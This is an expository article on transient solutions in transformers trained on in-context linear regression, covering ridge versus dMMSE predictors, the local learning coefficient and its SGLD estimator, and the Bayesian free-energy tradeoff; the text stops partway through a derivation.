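# Tracking the local learning coefficient through the rise and fall of transient solutions

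## What does it mean for a solution to rise and then fade during training?

A transient solution is a way of solving a task that governs a neural network's outputs for part of training and then gives way to another. Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. In some networks, the outputs come to match one recognisable algorithm, stay near it for a while, and finish training close to a different one. This is odd because one would expect training to gradually improve a single method.

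Small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) trained on linear regression problems show this rise and fall particularly clearly. Partway through training, they behave like ridge regression, a general statistical method that works on any problem of the same kind. Later, they behave like a method that works well only on the specific problems in their training data. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics concerned with models whose parameters are partly redundant, offers an explanation based on a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. It measures complexity with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

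### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model given a few translated word pairs can translate the next word. In the regression version, the examples are numbers, so we can write down exactly what the best answer would be.

A hidden list of $D$ numbers, the task vector $\mathbf{t}$, defines each task. An input $x$ is another list of $D$ numbers, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and its label is $y = \mathbf{t}^\top x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A training sequence consists of $K$ such pairs, all made with the same $\mathbf{t}$. At every position $k$, the network predicts $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the $k-1$ complete pairs before it, so it has no examples at the first position and fifteen at the sixteenth. The loss is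 the squared error averaged over all positions. The averaging matters because it includes the early positions, where different regression methods give different answers, while almost any sensible method gives the same answer once it has plenty of examples.

The remaining choice is where the task vectors come from. Earlier experiments drew a new task vector for every sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew $M$ task vectors once from a standard Gaussian distribution and trained on those alone. Each sequence uses one of the $M$ tasks, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise, so the same task can appear in many different sequences. $M$ is the task diversity of the training distribution.

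### Two ideal predictors

Under squared error, the best prediction is an average over all the task vectors that might have produced the examples so far, each weighted by its probability. That average depends on which tasks are considered possible before seeing any examples.

Suppose first that any vector from the Gaussian distribution is possible. The best estimate of the task at position $k$ is then ridge regression,

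$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k^{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ holds their labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a penalty that shrinks the estimate towards zero, and before any examples arrive the estimate is exactly zero. The prediction is the estimate multiplied into the new input, $(\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k)^\top x_k$.

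Now suppose that only the $M$ training tasks $\mathbf{t}_1, \dots, \mathbf{t}_M$ are possible, each equally likely. The best estimate becomes the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE:

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}_k^{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \mathbf{t}_m, \qquad w_m \propto e^{-E_m/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad E_m = \sum_{i<k} (\mathbf{t}_m^\top x_i - y_i)^2,$$

with the weights scaled to add up to one. Here $E_m$ is the total squared error of task $m$ on the examples so far, and the task's weight falls off exponentially as that error grows.

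In a toy example with $D = 1$, each task is a slope. The two training tasks have slopes 1 and −0.5, and the noise variance is 0.125. With no examples, dMMSE gives each task a weight of one half and estimates a slope of 0.25, while ridge estimates 0. The first pair is $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.4$. The prediction error is 0.1 for slope 1 and 0.65 for slope −0.5, so the unscaled weights are $e^{-0.04} \approx 0.961$ and $e^{-1.69} \approx 0.185$. After scaling, they are 0.84 and 0.16, and the dMMSE estimate is about 0.76. Ridge gives $0.2/0.375 \approx 0.53$. After a second pair, $x = 1$, $y = 0.9$, the weight on slope −0.5 is below one in ten thousand and the dMMSE estimate is 1.00, while the ridge estimate is 0.80. If the true task is one of the two, the dMMSE estimate approaches its slope much faster than the ridge estimate does.

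But ridge does better than dMMSE on a task from outside the list. If the true slope is 0.3 and both predictors see ten examples with inputs of size 1, then, ignoring the noise, ridge estimates 0.296. dMMSE puts more than 99% of its weight on slope 1, because 1 is slightly closer to 0.3 than −0.5 is, and more examples increase that weight.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally (2025)* calls dMMSE the "memorizing predictor" and ridge the "generalizing predictor." These names are fair because a network must hold all $M$ task vectors in its parameters in some form to compute dMMSE, but needs none of them to compute ridge.

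As $M$ grows, the two predictors converge, because a large sample of Gaussian tasks is hard to distinguish from the Gaussian itself. But at every finite $M$, dMMSE has lower expected loss on the training distribution, so ridge is at best a good approximation to the optimal predictor.

### What was known by 2023

Raventós and colleagues introduced this comparison mainly to study which of the two predictors a network resembles after training. Their main model was an eight-layer transformer with $D = 8$ and $K = 16$. The trained network's predictions were close to dMMSE's when there were few training tasks and close to ridge's when there were many. With many tasks, the network also solved new tasks that dMMSE could not. The task diversity threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. With the list of tasks fixed, training on more sequences per task moved the network's outputs towards dMMSE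 below this threshold and towards ridge above it.

In the same work, Raventós and colleagues found an early sign of transience in a smaller model. For $M$ up to $2^{10}$, the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression reached its minimum before the end of training, at a step that grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that for intermediate numbers of tasks, the loss on newly drawn Gaussian tasks first fell and then rose again during training. They called this forgetting, and later work took up the effect in this form. Other researchers have seen a similar effect in classification tasks, where the ability to learn from context appears and then fades.

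### Ridge first, dMMSE later

The most detailed study of the regression case is *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, who named the effect transient ridge. They trained 24 two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters each, at values of $M$ from 1 to $2^{15}$ plus one with unlimited tasks, all from the same initial parameters. The sequences had $D = 8$, $K = 16$ and noise variance 0.125. Training ran for 150,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with 1,024 sequences per step and no weight decay (a common penalty on large parameters). The task lists are nested, so each list contains all the smaller ones, and one "root task" belongs to every list.

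They saved 2,203 checkpoints per network, each a copy of the parameters at one training step, and measured each checkpoint's loss on three kinds of sequence: those from the root task, those from that network's own training tasks, and those from newly drawn Gaussian tasks. The loss on new tasks is the most informative, because a network that behaves like ridge does well on them and one that behaves like dMMSE with a short list does badly.

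Carroll and colleagues define the critical time as the training step at which this new-task loss is lowest. The results below are grouped by $M$.

| Task diversity $M$ | Loss on new Gaussian tasks | Behaviour at the end | Critical time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | no fall towards the ridge level | dMMSE | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | dips partway, then rises | dMMSE | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards the ridge level, then rises to the dMMSE level | dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 |
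| 182 and 256 | falls, then rises partway | between the two | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 and above | falls and stays down | ridge | 28,300 to 150,000 |

The middle row shows transient ridge in the full sense. A network trained on 128 tasks performs best on new tasks at step 14,700, then gets worse at them or stays bad for the remaining 135,000 steps, while it improves on the 128 it trains on. By step 14,700 it has processed about 15 million sequences, or well over 100,000 per task, so a shortage of data about the individual tasks is very unlikely to be what keeps it near ridge.

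Some of the boundaries in the table are less certain than they look. The networks at $M = 182$ and $M = 256$ were still improving very slowly when training stopped, so "between the two" may describe unfinished runs. At the largest values of $M$, the new-task loss never rises again, so the critical time is just the lowest point of the curve and doesn't mark a turn. This is presumably why it varies between 138,000 and 150,000 steps for $M$ of 1,024 and above. Critical times are also hard to compare because the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, rose linearly from zero over the first 50,000 steps, then stayed constant. Every turn from ridge towards dMMSE therefore began while the learning rate was still rising. If each step is weighted by its learning rate, a critical time of 14,700 represents more than ten times as much training as one of 3,000.

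The main results come from one random seed, but Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in three smaller architectures, with a slightly lower threshold. Their threshold of a few hundred tasks is far below the $2^{14}$ or more in Raventós and colleagues' main model. These thresholds are not directly comparable because the experiments differ in network depth and width, noise level, and training schedule.

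### Watching the outputs move

A rise in loss on new tasks does not show how the network behaves on the training tasks. In principle, the network could approach dMMSE directly on the training tasks while its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks changed for unrelated reasons. Carroll and colleagues checked this possibility with joint trajectory principal component analysis, a technique they adapted from molecular biology and neuroscience.

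They fixed 512 sequences from the root task, which every network trains on, and recorded all 16 predictions that each checkpoint makes on each sequence. These 8,192 numbers represent a checkpoint as a point in a space of possible behaviours, and a training run as a path through that space. They pooled the points from all 24 runs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. The top two directions give a flat map that shows all the paths together. They then placed the ideal ridge and dMMSE predictors on the map by computing their predictions on the same sequences.

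The first component mostly follows progress in training, tracking each network's loss on the root task. The second lines up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge. This alignment is informative because Carroll and colleagues computed the axes without the ideal predictors. On the map, the small-$M$ networks go directly to their dMMSE points. As $M$ grows, the paths bend more and more towards the ridge point before turning to dMMSE, and from $M = 362$ they go to ridge and remain there. So the detour does show up on a task from the training distribution.

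Carroll and colleagues also found that the predictions at the third, fourth and fifth positions in the sequence contribute most to the second component. At these positions the network has only two to four examples of an eight-dimensional task. These are too few to determine the answer, which therefore depends mostly on the prior, so one would expect ridge and dMMSE to differ here.

The map's two components account for only 27.5% of the variance in the outputs, so two networks that are close together on the map may differ a good deal in other directions. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because logarithmic spacing puts more weight on early training and gave noticeably different curves from even spacing.

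Carroll and colleagues raise a more serious worry themselves, which is that principal component analysis can produce curves with turning points even when the data has none. The leading components of a random walk in many dimensions, for example, are smooth waves, so plotting one against another produces arcs and loops. A path that swings towards ridge and back could be the same kind of artefact. They treat the turn as meaningful only because it coincides with the minimum of the new-task loss, which is measured without principal components. That seems right, since the loss curves are enough to support the case for transience without the map, which adds detail.

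"Ridge solution" and "dMMSE solution" refer to behaviour close to that of the two predictors, whatever mechanism produces it. A network whose predictions are close to ridge's on the test sequences need not compute the ridge formula internally, and Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether their transformers match either ideal predictor on every possible input.

### The puzzle

Networks at moderate $M$ end near dMMSE, as expected, because it has the lowest loss on the training distribution and training lowers the loss. But they first spend thousands of steps getting better at tasks from outside the list, which is surprising because no training sequence contains such a task and nothing in the objective rewards solving one. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this paradoxical. They find that new-task error also falls and then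 rises in kernel regression, a much simpler method with no layers to train, as the number of training examples grows, so the cause is probably not specific to transformers.

Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and ridge does look simpler than dMMSE, which must store 128 separate vectors. This bias would explain why ridge comes first, but not why the network later leaves it, since ridge is as simple at step 100,000 as it was at step 10,000. dMMSE's greater accuracy on the training tasks could explain the move away from ridge, but dMMSE has that advantage from the start, so accuracy alone gives no reason for the network to pass near ridge at all.

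## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated at a checkpoint?

Saying that ridge is simpler than dMMSE explains little unless we can measure simplicity in a trained network. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, treats a solution as simpler when a larger share of small changes to its parameters leave the loss nearly as low. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures complexity in this sense. Counting parameters wouldn't help, because the count stays at 2.65 million throughout training in each of Carroll and colleagues' main transformers.

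### Counting nearby low-loss parameters

Start from a local minimum $w^*$, a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the loss $L$. Here $L$ is the population loss, the expected loss over the whole data distribution. Draw a small ball around $w^*$ and pick a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than $L(w^*) + \varepsilon$. As the tolerance goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

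$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and when it equals 1 the formula reduces to $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases, so a relatively large region remains even at a strict tolerance.

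*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also expresses this in bits. Halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to pick out the low-loss region within the ball.

With one parameter and loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The volume here is a length, $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With $d$ parameters and loss $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the low-loss region is a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Ordinary statistical models, in which every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, also have $\lambda = d/2$.

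If the loss doesn't depend on one of the parameters, that parameter doesn't limit the region, and $\lambda$ falls by 1/2. If the loss depends on a parameter through $w^4$, the allowed range is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the parameter contributes 1/4 to $\lambda$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a quadratic parameter can vary over a range of 0.02 and a quartic one over a range of 0.2. Degeneracy means that the loss changes more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, along some directions.

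| Loss near the minimum at zero | Parameters | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$ | 3 | 3/2 |
| $100w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.01w_3^2$ | 3 | 3/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with $w_3$ unused | 3 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ | 3 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 2 | 1/2 (with $m = 2$) |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 2 | 1/4 |

The contributions add up only when each parameter has its own term in the loss. In the last two rows, the loss is a product that is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with long thin arms. For $w_1^2 w_2^2$ on the square from −1 to 1, the area of this region is exactly $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12 \log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$. The general formula needs a multiplicity to account for the logarithm, which comes from the arms.

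The first two rows have the same LLC even though their curvatures differ. For a loss of $a w^2$, the allowed range of $w$ has width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/a}$. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes this range ten times narrower at every tolerance, which changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, which is why Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin.

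Lau and colleagues prove a more general version. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers, so it can alter $c$ but not $\lambda$. This matters for neural networks because their parameters can often be changed in this way without affecting the outputs. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), for example, one can multiply the weights and biases into a layer by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten. This rescaling changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC.

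Exact values are also known for some models that statisticians use in practice. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives $\lambda = 3/4$ for a mixture of two normal distributions with three free parameters, when the data come from a single standard normal distribution. An ordinary three-parameter model would have $\lambda = 3/2$. The mixture's value is lower because its parameters are partly redundant. For example, when both component means are zero, changing the mixing proportions does not change the distribution.

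### What has an LLC and what doesn't

An LLC belongs to one parameter setting of one architecture under one loss function. Changing any of these can change it.

Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 w_2^2 x$, the target is always zero, and the inputs have variance 1. The squared-error loss is then $w_1^2 w_2^4$, and the model outputs zero for every input whenever $w_1 = 0$ or $w_2 = 0$. Near $w_1 = 0, w_2 = 1$, the loss behaves like $w_1^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. Near $w_1 = 1, w_2 = 0$, it behaves like $w_2^4$, so the LLC is 1/4.

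The architecture can give a complicated function a lower LLC than a simple one. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter between 0 and 1, $f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. When $f_1$ is the right answer, the LLC at $w = 1$ is 1/2. When $f_2$ is the right answer, the LLC at $w = 0$ is 1/16, because the loss there grows only as $w^{16}$. By this measure, the lookup table is far simpler for the model to implement. They consider the example contrived, since the parameters of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, and they conjecture that the LLC might track a more general kind of complexity in real networks.

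The loss function depends on the data distribution, so the loss landscape around the same transformer parameters is different with 16 training tasks than with 128. Their LLC can therefore depend on the task diversity $M$.

The ideal ridge and dMMSE formulas have no LLC, because they are functions without transformer parameters. Carroll and colleagues therefore assign LLCs to transformer parameters that approximately implement each formula. Since dMMSE stores $M$ vectors, it is reasonable to guess that the parameters implementing it are more complex, but testing this requires measuring their LLCs.

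### Turning volume into an average loss

Nobody can directly measure a volume in 2.65 million dimensions, so Lau and colleagues' estimator instead measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters move randomly near $w^*$.

To see why this works, take the case $m = 1$ and let $u$ be the excess loss, $L(w) - L(w^*)$. If the volume with excess loss below $u$ is $c\,u^\lambda$, then the amount of volume at excess loss $u$ is proportional to $u^{\lambda - 1}$. Now sample parameters at random, with each setting weighted by $e^{-n\beta u}$ so that low-loss settings come up more often. The average excess loss is

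$$\frac{\int_0^\infty u \cdot u^{\lambda-1} e^{-n\beta u}\,du}{\int_0^\infty u^{\lambda-1} e^{-n\beta u}\,du} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ therefore gives $\lambda$. This assumes that the power law holds over the whole range of sampled losses.

Here $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, a term borrowed from physics. They always appear as a product, so it's simplest to treat $n\beta$ as one quantity. It acts as an effective sample size, because Bayesian inference weights parameters the same way and a larger sample penalises extra loss more heavily.

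### The estimator step by step

The estimator needs a distribution to sample from that stays near the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues use the localised Gibbs posterior,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ data points. The second term makes settings far from $w^*$ unlikely. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strong this pull is.

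They sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which looks much like ordinary training with added noise. The sampler starts at the checkpoint, $w_1 = w^*$. At each step it draws a small batch of data, computes the batch loss $L_B$ and its gradient, and moves to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w^* - w_t)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in each coordinate. The gradient pushes the parameters towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out.

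A run of such steps is a chain. Because each chain starts exactly at $w^*$, its excess loss starts at zero and climbs before it levels off. Including these early steps would make the estimate too low, so researchers usually discard them as "burn-in". They often run several chains with different noise and average over all of them. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\right].$$

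The average normally reuses the batch losses that the sampler computed for its gradients, which saves computation. Hoogland and colleagues put the total at 100 to 10,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, each requiring about as much computation as one training step.

Lau and colleagues derived the estimator from one of Watanabe's theorems on Bayesian model selection, using $\beta = 1/\log n$. The theorem applies to the sampling distribution with the pull toward the checkpoint included, and shows that the estimator recovers an exponent for that distribution. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this exponent equals the LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work. Using small batches instead of the full dataset removes a further guarantee, because SGLD then samples only approximately from the intended distribution.

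### A worked example

Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is $0.125 + w_1^2 + w_2^4$, with $w_3$ unused. The checkpoint is at zero, where the loss is 0.125. The true LLC is $1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4$.

With $n\beta = 100$ and a pull weak enough to ignore, once the chain has spread out, the quadratic direction adds $0.5/100 = 0.005$ to the average loss and the quartic direction adds $0.25/100 = 0.0025$. The average sampled loss is 0.1325, so the estimate is $100 \times (0.1325 - 0.125) = 0.75$.

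With a noticeable pull, the estimate drops. The values below come from working out the averages for this loss under the localised Gibbs posterior.

| $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Estimate (true value 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | close to 0 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.68 |

Without the pull toward the checkpoint, the sampler could drift along an unused direction to another solution and measure that one instead. But if the pull is too strong, it holds the parameters so close to the checkpoint that the loss barely rises, and the estimate reflects the pull more than the landscape. Raising $n\beta$ corrects this by making the loss confine the parameters more tightly than the pull does.

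The pull also makes the estimate sensitive to curvature, although the LLC itself is not. Replacing $w_1^2$ with $0.01w_1^2$ leaves $\lambda$ at 3/4, but at $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$ it lowers this direction's contribution to the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. At $\gamma = 100$, the contribution after the replacement is only 0.01. A direction contributes its full amount only if the loss along it is steep compared with the pull.

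Besides weighting the loss, $n\beta$ determines how fine a structure the estimate can resolve. For the one-parameter loss $0.001w^2 + w^4$, the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the true LLC is 1/2. But at $n\beta = 100$, most sampled parameters are far enough from zero that the quartic term dominates, and the estimate is about 0.25. The estimate approaches 1/2 only when $n\beta$ is far above a million. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) describes the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial" for this reason. An estimate from a real network is best understood as the complexity at a chosen scale, and it may differ from the limiting value in the definition.

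In practice, the scale is chosen partly for convenience. With a million data points, Lau and colleagues' rule gives $n\beta = n/\log n \approx 72{,}000$. Hoogland and colleagues replace the dataset size with the batch size, which gives about 145 for a batch of 1,000, because a large $n\beta$ requires such small steps that the chains take too long to explore. Chen and Murfet note that Watanabe's theorem still holds when $\beta$ is a constant multiple of $1/\log n$. But the theorem concerns the limit of large $n$, so we can't use it to tell how close the estimate is at any particular setting.

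Ideally, the step size $\eta$ would affect how long the chain takes to settle but not the estimate it settles at. For the loss $w^2$ with $n\beta = 100$ and no pull, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and adds noise. At $\eta = 0.001$, the estimate settles at 0.53, close to the true value of 0.50. At $\eta = 0.01$, it settles at 1.0, and above $\eta = 0.02$ each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. A very small step makes the estimate much too low if the chain is short. At $\eta = 0.00001$, the excess loss has reached only about 63% of its final level after 500 steps. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting to get right. Some later work, such as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) on language models, adapts it separately for each parameter.

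### Checking the estimator against known values

The estimator is hard to test because mathematicians have worked out the true learning coefficient for very few kinds of network. The most realistic of these is the deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear units between them. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but many different stacks multiply out to the same matrix, so its loss landscape is highly degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient.

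Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 parameters to about 100 million. They randomly reduced the rank of half the weight matrices, on average, which makes the networks more degenerate and varies the true coefficient. Each network generated its own training data, so its parameters were a global minimum. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10% of each. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across all sizes. They remained accurate when Lau and colleagues instead trained a network for 50,000 steps and applied the estimator to the final parameters, which is closer to how researchers use it.

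This is good evidence that the method can work in a very large parameter space. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that earlier comparisons with true values had used only toy models with two parameters.

There are three reasons to be careful about extending the result to transformers. First, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among the global minima, while the experiment measured the LLC at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close in these networks but aren't certain. Second, they chose the sampler settings separately for each size class, following tuning advice that came largely from their experience with deep linear networks. The settings may need different tuning in a network whose true LLC is unknown. Third, the data came from the model itself, so they automatically satisfied some technical conditions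 of the theory that may fail on real data.

A separate test partly covers nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower standard sampler on a ReLU network with fewer than 1,000 parameters. The slower sampler uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so SGLD's small batches did little harm in this network. However, the true value is unknown, so the comparison would miss any error that both samplers share. Lau and colleagues also rescaled the layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, as it should, but they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

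Furman and Lau say that the accuracy of local learning coefficient estimates in nonlinear networks can't be tested without substantial new mathematics. Progress since then has been limited. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds, which can show that an estimate is too high but can't confirm that it is correct.

For larger nonlinear networks, the available evidence concerns the consistency of LLC estimates rather than their accuracy. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Its estimated LLC was around 1,000, compared with 930,000 if every parameter counted fully, and the estimate varied little over 80 training runs. When an image classifier's true LLC is unknown, they recommend comparing estimates only between networks measured in the same way. Likewise, for checkpoints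 of a regression transformer, a rise or fall in the estimate under fixed settings is more trustworthy than the number itself.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training has usually not reached one. The estimator still returns a number, but its meaning is less clear.

The estimate can be negative when the checkpoint is not at a minimum, although no true LLC can be. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and the checkpoint is at $w = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.01. With $n\beta = 100$ and a weak pull toward the checkpoint, the sampler moves to the minimum and spreads out around it, at an average loss of 0.005. The estimate is then $100 \times (0.005 - 0.01) = -0.5$. If the sampler reaches a nearby minimum with LLC $\lambda$, and the checkpoint's loss is higher than the minimum's by $g$, the estimate is near $\lambda - n\beta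 g$. A gap of 0.01 therefore lowers the estimate by about 1 at $n\beta = 100$ and by about 720 at $n\beta = 72{,}000$, which is another reason to use a small $n\beta$ during training.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from negative estimates that the sampler must have visited a sizeable region with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the checkpoint was not a minimum. A positive estimate does not show that the checkpoint was a minimum. In a large network, thousands of steep directions can each contribute up to 1/2, so the total can stay well above zero even when the remaining slope makes it too low.

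A stronger pull stops the sampler from drifting away, but doesn't make the estimate correct. In the example above, $\gamma = 10{,}000$ raises the estimate from −0.5 to about −0.03, but the LLC at the minimum is 0.5. A stable estimate under strong localisation is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training and acknowledge this problem. They are not surprised that the method works close to a minimum, since Lau and colleagues' trained linear networks were probably not exactly at one either. They are more surprised that it seems to work further away. They cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their inputs), where the estimates were sensible throughout training, and they report stable estimates in their own transformers when the localisation is strong enough. They suggest that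 the procedure might be measuring the LLC of a different loss function, one that does have a critical point at the current parameters. They have no theory of what that function would be and call this an open problem.

Furman and Lau tested a modified version of the estimate on a deep linear network, where they know what the network is doing. When such a network starts from very small weights, it passes near a series of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but can still fall in some directions. At each saddle, the network computes a matrix of higher rank than before. The estimate rose whenever the loss dropped and the network moved to the next saddle. So the estimate can follow real changes in a network's structure away from minima, though the experiment doesn't establish that its values at the saddles are correct.

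Chen and Murfet offer a partial explanation. They study models of token sequences and break the data distribution down into patterns of different strengths. Under certain assumptions, they prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to the weakest patterns. The estimate then describes the loss landscape for a simplified data distribution without those patterns. A checkpoint can be close to a minimum of this simplified loss even if it isn't at a minimum of the real one.

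This idea applies to transient ridge only by analogy, because Chen and Murfet's result is about discrete tokens, not regression. The analogy is attractive because a network that behaves like ridge has learned the broad Gaussian spread of the tasks but not yet the $M$ individual ones, so it might be near a minimum of the loss for unlimited tasks. But ridge-like parameters may not be a local minimum of the real loss on $M$ tasks, since the network continues to reduce that loss as it moves towards dMMSE.

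A smaller mismatch is that the theory assumes a loss built from independent observations, while the regression loss averages predictions at overlapping positions in the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues recomputed their estimates with a loss that meets the assumption. The order of the checkpoints stayed the same, and the values were almost identical except at the final checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher estimate.

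## Why would a simpler, worse-fitting solution come first?

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with a result from Bayesian statistics. When data are scarce, Bayesian inference can favour a simple solution over a complex one that fits slightly better. The preference reverses as data accumulate. Singular learning theory expresses this tradeoff in a formula that combines the loss and the LLC.

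### The free-energy formula

Bayesian inference never settles on a single parameter setting. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, which gives the plausibility of each setting before any data arrive. After $n$ data points, each setting has weight $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those points. The loss here must be a negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model makes the data improbable. The total weight of a region $U$ of parameter space is

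$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Dividing $Z_n(U)$ by the total for the whole parameter space gives the posterior probability of the region $U$. The local free energy is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

Watanabe's formula describes how the free energy of a region around a local minimum $w^*$ grows with $n$:

$$-\log Z_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n + \text{lower-order terms}.$$

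Logarithms here are natural. In a simple case, the formula follows from the volume law that defines the LLC. Assume a flat prior and multiplicity 1, and replace $L_n$ with the population loss $L$. If the volume with excess loss below $u$ is $c\,u^\lambda$, then

$$Z_n(U) \approx e^{-nL(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-nu}\,c\lambda u^{\lambda-1}\,du = e^{-nL(w^*)}\,c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Taking minus the logarithm gives the two main terms plus a constant. The factor $n^{-\lambda}$ appears because a parameter setting keeps most of its weight only if its excess loss is below about $1/n$, and the volume of such settings is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. With more data, the set of acceptable parameters shrinks, and it shrinks more slowly around a solution with a low LLC.

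Lau and colleagues also give the next terms. One is $-(m-1)\log\log n$, where $m$ is the multiplicity. The others, which include the constant above and the effect of the prior, do not grow with $n$.

Furman and Lau describe the result as a far-reaching generalisation of the Laplace approximation, a classical method that treats the loss near its minimum as quadratic in every direction. Under that approximation, every minimum of a network with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so the complexity term is the same for every solution and cancels when solutions are compared. The tradeoff between ridge and dMMSE therefore depends on degeneracy, which lets two solutions in the same network have different LLCs.

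### Comparing two solutions

Let region $A$ surround a simple solution and region $B$ a complex one that fits better. The total for the whole parameter space cancels when we divide one posterior probability by the other, so the logarithm of their ratio is just the difference between the two free energies:

$$\log\frac{p_n(A)}{p_n(B)} = \Delta\lambda\,\log n - \Delta L\,n + \text{lower-order terms}.$$

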